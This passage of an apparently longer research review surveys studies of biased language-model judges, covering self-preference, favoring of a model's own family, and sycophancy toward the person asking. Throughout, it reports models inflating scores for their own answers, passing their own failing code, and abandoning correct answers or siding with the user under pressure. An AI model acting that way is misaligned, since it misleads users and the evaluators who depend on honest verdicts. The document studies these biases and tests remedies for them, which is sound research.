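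Each judge gave its scores and rankings in response to the same prompt, which showed it all eight answers. The experiment therefore compares two measures of bias and can't show whether Terra would favor itself less if it saw and scored each answer separately. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's also exposes the bias. In the example, the author scores its own answer 0.5 higher than the rival's, although the rival's true value is 1 higher.

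### Favoring the family

Some of what looks like self-preference is a preference for the model family. Ansari and colleagues found that the two judges in a family placed the family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. That average includes the judge that wrote each answer, so it doesn't isolate the preference of the other judge in the family. If both judges count equally, the two published averages imply that the judge that wrote an answer places it about 1.4 positions higher than judges from other families do, and the other judge places it about 1.2 positions higher. Most of the bias in this experiment could therefore be a preference that the whole family shares.

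Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated family preference by never letting a model judge its own answers. They used two model sizes from each of four families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, and collected 9,312 pairwise verdicts.

The researchers measured bias by comparing how much support the same answers got from judges inside and outside the model family that wrote them. Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and the average over the four families was 6.7 points. By comparison, the typical gap between neighboring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard was 1.1 points. A simpler measure compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen favored its family by 16 points and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

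Familiar wording may explain much of this preference. A judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in its own family's answers as in other families'. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family shrank by 61%. A smaller effect remained, and the reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference. The evidence from rubrics is weaker, because Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference persisted on programming tasks when they compared answers that were similarly easy for judges to predict.

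### Five forced choices in place of one

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether forced choice reduces self-preference. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval, and two other models, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. To check these labels, three people sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality. Their groups agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, many of which were deliberately close in quality.

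Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The measure of bias is:

bias = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (the same share for a designated answer when the judge wrote neither)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, firmly picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. Its baseline was 43.4%, so its bias was 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers, with a bias of −22.9 points. Eight of the 20 models significantly favored themselves, nine favored others, and three showed no clear bias.

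The subtraction probably doesn't remove general preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their baseline counts each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it equals half the rate at which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that likes lists no matter who writes them, and uses more lists than other models do, will pick its own answers more often than the baseline, and the measure will count this as self-preference. If a model writes in a style that it rates lower as a judge, its measured bias will be negative, which might explain the results for some of the nine models that favored others.

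To reduce the bias, the researchers changed the prompt for four models that strongly favored their own answers. The new prompt told the judge to choose between the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before giving a final verdict. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first didn't reliably reduce the bias.

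One model accounts for most of this reduction. The average reduction for the other three (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) was only about 10% or 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the 31.5%.

The experiment also doesn't compare forced choice with scoring, because both conditions were forced choices. The paper describes the baseline as pointwise scoring, but the baseline biases are identical to those from the main experiment, where the judge had to pick the better of two answers and couldn't declare a tie. The improvement may come from splitting the judgment into parts or from the new prompt's wording, which includes the claim that the method "helps reduce cognitive bias."

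The paper describes a majority vote over the five dimensions, but the prompt allows the judge to output only a single letter. The output therefore contains no separate votes to count, and it is unclear whether the judges made five choices.

Splitting the verdict into five questions resembles a remedy for the halo effect, but it differs from the forced-choice format used to rate managers, in which all the options describe one person. Each of the five questions compares the judge's own answer with another, so self-preference could decide all five. A format closer to the one used for managers would ask whether an answer is more accurate than it is clear, but that wouldn't show which of two answers is better.

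A proper test of the format would have the same judges evaluate the same answers under four conditions: one overall score, five separate scores, one overall choice, and five recorded choices. Comparing the results would separate the effect of choosing between answers instead of scoring them from the effect of splitting one judgment into five.

### Rubrics compared with pairwise verdicts

Pombal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on format. They had nine open models judge answers on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas." Self-preference was considerably stronger when the models compared answers in pairs than when they scored answers one at a time or marked them against a rubric. The researchers suggest that seeing the two answers together makes it easier for a judge to identify its own.

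Rubrics don't eliminate the bias, even when their criteria are objective. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was whether the code passed a particular test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. Its verdicts were still 97% accurate overall, so high accuracy doesn't rule out self-preference.

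Self-preference can be large enough to change a leaderboard. Pombal and colleagues tested it on HealthBench, which contains 5,000 medical conversations with human-written rubrics, including subjective criteria such as tone. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges, after subtracting the judge's usual leniency or severity. Gemma 3 4B overscored its own answers by nearly 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 by 4.6. Llama judges didn't favor their own answers. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that describe a fault, such as wordiness.

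### Disguising who wrote the answer

Matching the two answers for how familiar they seem to the judge would cancel self-preference, because any bonus for familiar text would apply equally to both. Removing the models' names isn't enough, because the judge can still respond to the writing. An evaluator would have to change the text itself, for example by having a third model paraphrase both answers, which would work if the paraphrases seemed equally familiar to the judge.

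Mahbub and Feng tested a version of this in 2025, using synonyms and paraphrases to disguise answers to reading comprehension questions. Roytburg and colleagues later repeated the experiment with their baseline. Two of the three judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, favored other models' wrong answers over their own, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Only Llama 4 Scout favored its own, by 6.5 points, so there was little true self-preference for a disguise to remove on this task.

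Some evidence suggests that a disguise might work better elsewhere. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether they had written each answer. On the programming tasks, the ratio of wrong passes was 1.88 for a judge's own answers that it recognized and 0.72 for those it didn't. But the recognized answers may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that hiding the author would have lowered the ratio.

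Rewording an answer to disguise its author doesn't correct the judge's mistaken beliefs. Suppose the model that wrote answer B in the bread example now judges it against answer A. Its mistaken belief that dry fridge air makes bread go stale will probably lead it to prefer answer B in any wording. A paraphrase would change the verdict only if it changed the explanation, which would make it a different answer.

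### Other judges and panels

The simplest way to avoid self-preference is to use a judge from a model family that wrote neither answer, though such a judge can still favor one company's models over another's. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons that Han and Kim studied, GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI's models but strongly favored Anthropic's, relative to human votes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored their own companies' models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavored Anthropic's.

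A panel of judges dilutes each member's bias, but including a judge that wrote one of the answers doesn't always help. Suppose two outside judges each pick the better answer 70% of the time, independently, and a third judge wrote the worse answer and always votes for it. The majority is wrong whenever either outside judge makes a mistake, which happens 51% of the time. Dropping the third judge and flipping a coin when the other two disagree lowers the error rate to 30%.

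The clinical rankings show the same problem on a smaller scale. Averaged over all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 fifth. When each model's ranking of its own answers is excluded, Sonnet moves ahead, with an average rank of 4.46 to Sol's 4.68. Every model ranked its own answers, but the effects didn't cancel out because Sol favored its own answers much more than Sonnet did.

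In experiments, panels of judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on code with the majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's own answers fell from 20 to 4. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be statistically reliable. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that gave each family equal weight.

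Panels work best when their members make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. In comparisons where three cheap judges from different companies all picked a winner, Han and Kim found that all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time. The best single judges also matched the human voters' ranking of the models more closely than a majority vote of five judges did.

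A separate 2026 analysis by the Arena team, which Han and Kim summarize, found similar problems. Twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons that people had already voted on. Most of the judges favored their own answers and those of sibling models, and they agreed with one another far more than with the voters. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter had picked it only 60.6% of the time. Each comparison had only one vote, so some of the disagreement probably reflects unusual or careless votes rather than a bias that the judges share.

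## Sycophancy toward the person who asks for the verdict

Self-preference always favors the judge's own answer, but a sycophantic judge can give opposite verdicts on the same two answers depending on who asks.

Faking on a personality test is more predictable than sycophancy. Job applicants fake in their own interest and mostly agree on what an employer wants, so a test builder can measure how attractive each statement is before anyone applies. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) note in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that the ancient idea of a sycophant also assumed flattery for personal gain. A model can be sycophantic without that motive, but only if it has some sign of what the asker thinks, and that sign varies between askers.

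Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.4, and the judge adds 0.6 to any answer that someone in the prompt supports.

| What the prompt reveals | A − B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's opinion | +0.4 | A |
| The asker thinks A is right | +0.4 + 0.6 = +1.0 | A |
| The asker thinks B is right | +0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | B |
| One person supports A and another supports B | +0.4 + 0.6 − 0.6 = +0.4 | A |

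Matching the answers on general desirability doesn't help, because the 0.6 comes from the asker's remark, not the answers. An evaluator can remove the bias only by leaving out the opinion or by giving both answers equal support. To do the latter, one prompt could include two people who endorse different answers, or the asker could endorse A in one run and B in another.

### The same argument as a rebuttal and as a rival answer

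Kim and Khashabi tested whether models accept an argument more readily from a user than when they judge it beside their own answer. The experiment had four steps:

1. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. The questions came from five datasets covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, with 300 from each.
2. For each model, the researchers selected questions on which another model had disagreed. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and when it was wrong, the other model was right.
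3. In the rebuttal condition, the other model's full reasoning appeared as the user's next message, and the first model had to give a final answer.
4. In the judge condition, the first model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and had to decide which was correct.

The table shows how often each model adopted the other answer, first on all questions and then only on those it had answered correctly.

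| Model | All questions: rebuttal | All questions: judge | Own answer right: rebuttal | Own answer right: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 27.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 23.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 26.8% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 80.3% | 43.4% |
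| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% | 45.2% | 31.1% |

Seven of the eight models accepted the argument more often when it was presented as a rebuttal, and GPT-4o mini accepted it less often. Most of the average difference comes from the three Llama models, whose acceptance rates were about 26 points higher for rebuttals, compared with about 4 points for the other five models.

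The judge condition mostly made models less likely to switch answers, and only slightly better at telling a good argument from a bad one. Models also gave up wrong answers less often as judges, 55.7% of the time compared with 66.4% after a rebuttal. If half of the original answers were right and models otherwise kept their own answer, they would end up 62.3% accurate as judges and 60.6% accurate after a rebuttal.

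The wording of a rebuttal made a bigger difference than the format. When the user's message contained only a different answer and a request to weigh it against the earlier analysis, models accepted the answer 24.1% of the time. They accepted it 53.8% of the time when the user wrote "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", and 84.5% of the time when the user wrote "The answer should be C". None of these messages included a reason. For DeepSeek V3, acceptance rose from 8.1% for the bare answer to 83.4% for the most assertive message. Only the bare answer came with a request to consider the earlier analysis, which may explain part of this rise.

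### What separates a rebuttal from a judging task

Kim and Khashabi's two conditions differ in several ways, so the results don't show that comparison itself reduced sycophancy. Besides presenting both answers together, the judge prompt no longer attributes the argument to the user and omits the earlier turn in which the model committed to an answer. It also asks the model to analyze both lines of reasoning before deciding, whereas the rebuttal prompt asks only for a letter. Kim and Khashabi don't mention swapping the order of the answers, so position bias could have affected the judge results.

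Other experiments change fewer things at once, and some of them help show whether the number of turns matters. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models gave in more often over several turns than in one. But a single turn was enough to change some answers, and objections without any content had little effect on two of the models. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) warns that SycEval, a common test of sycophancy, can't settle this question because it varies the timing and the strength of the user's objections together.

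*Jagged Judges* (2026) suggests that new arguments matter more than extra turns. Nine models judged material such as possibly harmful or toxic text, chosen to include many uncertain cases. The researchers then challenged the verdicts for up to ten turns. When they repeated one mild objection, such as a counterargument, the judges kept about 80% of their verdicts, and almost all of the changes came in the first two turns. When another model adapted its arguments to the judge's replies, the judges kept about 80% after one turn but only about 50% after ten. Where the right verdict was known, the changes lowered the judges' accuracy far more often than they raised it.

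Most of these judges assessed one item at a time, so pointwise scoring doesn't prevent sycophancy. Consistency doesn't guarantee resistance to it either. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable judge when the researchers repeated or trivially altered the prompt, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

### Taking the user out of the question

Sycophancy also falls when the prompt no longer attributes an opinion to the user, even in a single-turn prompt with nothing to compare. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three models on the same claims in different wordings. Plain questions produced almost no sycophancy, while phrasing the same content as a statement raised the score by 24 percentage points. "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes," and "I am convinced" produced more than either a plain statement or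 a stated belief.

In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from questions. They rewrote 300 requests for relationship advice as statements, questions, conditionals and commands, and the grammatical form alone made no systematic difference. What the user implied mattered more. The two results are compatible if a question helps only when it hides the user's view, as "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" does and "It's the dry air, isn't it?" does not.

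*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* measures how models' judgments of a person's conduct change when that person is the user. Seven models assessed 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one condition, the prompt asked for an assessment of "the narrator's actions." In the other, the post arrived as a message from the user. The paper compares each model's reply to the user with its majority verdict across five versions of the first prompt.

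The models dropped between 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of their critical judgments when they replied to the author. They rarely shifted in the other direction (4.0% for Llama and none for Claude). These rates imply that Claude criticized 94% of the authors when it judged them as strangers and 68% when it answered them directly. For Llama, the share fell from 87.5% to about 47%.

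Some of the criticism may be missing simply because models weren't asked to evaluate when they replied to authors, so they could offer comfort or practical advice without addressing who was at fault. A language model judge is always asked for a verdict, which may protect it somewhat. However, models also became more sycophantic when the prompt described the user's mood, and that difference can't come from a missing instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose by 17 to 25 percentage points.

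*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) offers some evidence that asking for a verdict reduces sycophancy. Simulated users discussed 38 contested topics with 13 assistants in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The users repeatedly asked for the assistant's opinion in direct conversations, and argued a side without ever asking in indirect ones. The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it sided with users who held opposite views. The median sycophancy rate was 50% in direct conversations and 79% in indirect ones.

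Users stated their view from the first turn in both kinds of conversation, so assistants were still sycophantic on half of the topics when asked for an opinion. The two rates also measure slightly different things, because an assistant in the indirect conversations could count as agreeing by conceding the user's arguments without stating an opinion.

Nogueira and colleagues also criticize opinion questionnaires for models because they contain no user whose views the model could echo. The same criticism applies to the forced-choice questionnaires that reduced socially desirable responding, so they don't show how a model would choose if the person asking supported one of the options.

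Judging tasks differ from rebuttals in several ways, and the absence of the user is the best-supported explanation for their lower sycophancy. Extra turns seem to matter mainly when they bring new arguments. To test whether comparing the two sides also reduces sycophancy, an experiment would have to show both sides while keeping the user in the prompt.

### Bets and disputes

Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, did this with bets. In a typical prompt, the user says that Kilimanjaro is the tallest mountain, a friend says that it is Everest, and the user asks the model who wins. The researchers used 100 factual questions, gave the correct claim to each person in turn, and presented the claims in both orders. They ran each resulting prompt 50 times, for 20,000 verdicts per model. The last column in the table shows how often the model chose the user overall, minus the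 50% that would be fair.

| Model | Chose the user when the user was right | Chose the user when the user was wrong | Lean toward the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.0% | 18.2% | +6.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 21.2% | +3.0 points |
| Mistral Large | 84.6% | 6.0% | −4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82.8% | 3.4% | −6.9 points |

Gemini and GPT-4o favored the user even though the prompt included both claims. Mistral and Claude favored the friend, which is still a bias that depends on who is asking. Claude ruled against the user in 17% of the bets the user had won, but ruled for the user in only 3% of the bets the user had lost.

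The order of the claims also mattered. Gemini leaned toward the user by 11.5 points when the user's claim came second, and by less than one point when it came first. To cancel both biases, an evaluator therefore needs four prompts for each pair.

In another test, the prompt contained only one answer and asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?" The bias against the user disappeared. Three of the four models significantly favored the user, and the fourth showed no clear preference. This test comes closest to comparing pointwise and pairwise judging when the judge can see the asker's view, and it suggests that the format can reverse the bias in some models.

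The cause may be the friend rather than the format, though. Agreeing with the user in a bet makes someone else lose, whereas nobody loses when the user asks "Am I right?" Ben Natan and Tsur suspect that training for fairness makes some models overcompensate when agreeing would harm a third person, but they didn't test this. The same overcompensation might not occur in an ordinary pairwise comparison, where choosing one answer doesn't hurt anyone.

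In a properly balanced version of the bets, two friends of the user make the claims and the user has no stake. GPT-4o and Claude showed no significant preference for either friend. Gemini and Mistral still favored the second friend, which is an order effect.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found a much stronger lean toward the person asking in disputes without a factual answer. They wrote 60 such disputes, over matters such as roommates' cleaning habits, inheritances and child custody. Each prompt gave both parties' accounts in full, one labeled "my side" and the other "their side," and the model had to answer "You" or "Them." Versions of the same dispute differed only in the labels and the order of the accounts.

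They measured the lean in logits, the logarithm of the odds of one answer over the other. Moving the label "my side" from one account to the other shifted GPT-4.1's preference by 9.3 logits on average, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by 16.1. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise find a dispute evenly balanced, and the label shifts it equally in either direction (4.65 logits each way), it would side with the user about 99% of the time, whichever side the user was on. In a minority of disputes, though, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

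Every prompt included both parties' arguments, and the model had to choose between them. Comparing the two sides therefore doesn't cancel sycophancy when the person asking belongs to one of them.

### Hiding the asker's view

Instructions to ignore the asker worked poorly in the disputes. Qwen stayed strongly biased under all of them. GPT-4.1 became less biased when told to ignore which party was the user, but when told not to be sycophantic, its bias reversed to 5.9 logits against the user.

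Christian and Mazor then replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q." These labels hide which party is the user, so the model can't favor the user. The researchers also showed the resulting blind verdict to a model that had been told who the user was. GPT-4.1 followed the blind verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favored the user and 76% when it didn't, so an evaluator would do better to use the blind verdict directly.

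Deleting the asker's opinion from the prompt may not be enough to hide who is asking, because many assistants also receive a user profile or a record of earlier conversations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models on messages that invite unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. A judge should therefore run in a new session without the asker's profile or history.

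The opinion can also be in the material the judge evaluates. If the user in the bread example had written "It must be the dry air in the fridge," the judge would see support for answer B in the question. UK AISI's remedy for chatbots, which has another model turn the statement into a question before the chatbot answers, could be adapted here. The judge would see "Does dry air make bread go stale faster in the fridge?" and both answers. The neutral version would work for checking accuracy, but not for judging how tactfully an answer corrects the user.

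Other cues can act like an endorsement of one answer, even when they don't come from the asker. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false dates or sources to the two answers in a comparison. GPT-4o's verdicts on everyday questions shifted by 30% toward whichever answer was dated 2025 rather than 1950, and the judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tests another cue by telling the judge that 60% to 90% of people hold a certain opinion.

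No published experiment appears to have told a judge which answer the asker prefers and then compared the scores it gives each answer separately with its pairwise choices. Such a test would need pairs in which the better answer is known, and three versions of each prompt: one without an opinion, one that endorses the better answer and one that endorses the worse. It would also need fine-grained scores, since coarse ones can hide a bias.

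### When the people choosing like agreement

Developers have long trained chatbots on people's choices between two answers. If the format prevented sycophancy, these choices should not reward it.

Choi and colleagues summarize *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) as finding that both human raters and the models trained on their choices often preferred a sycophantic answer to a truthful correction. The rater is often the person who asked the question, or plays that role, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater.

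Newer evidence suggests that this preference is real but small. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined three datasets of human choices. Chatbot Arena contains users' votes on answers to their own questions. For HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment contains choices from people in five countries, collected to represent a range of values.

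| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in Community Alignment. This preference was often justified, since it was common when the user's claim was valid, but it also appeared when the user was wrong. For mistaken moral claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2 points in Community Alignment. The format was broadly similar, so the difference probably comes from who was choosing, what they were asked and which examples they saw.

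Models may learn most of their sycophancy before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers. On opinion questions, SmolLM3 agreed with the user 71% of the time before fine-tuning, and 92% of the time both after it and after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average.

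These results weaken the claim that pairwise choices taught models to flatter. But people who compared answers side by side still tended to favor agreement, so the results don't show that comparison prevents flattery.

Replacing the human with a language model judge doesn't prevent sycophancy if the judge's criteria favor agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Claude Opus wrote scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Under one rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. For all 20 values, rubrics that emphasized the value produced more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that emphasized its opposite (39.9% versus 36.9% on average). The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among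 randomly chosen values, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

Matching could help with the human data. A developer could train only on pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable, since agreeableness could not have decided those choices. These made up 40% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the collection. But this would also discard the pairs in which someone chose a correction over flattery, which are the ones that teach a model when to disagree.
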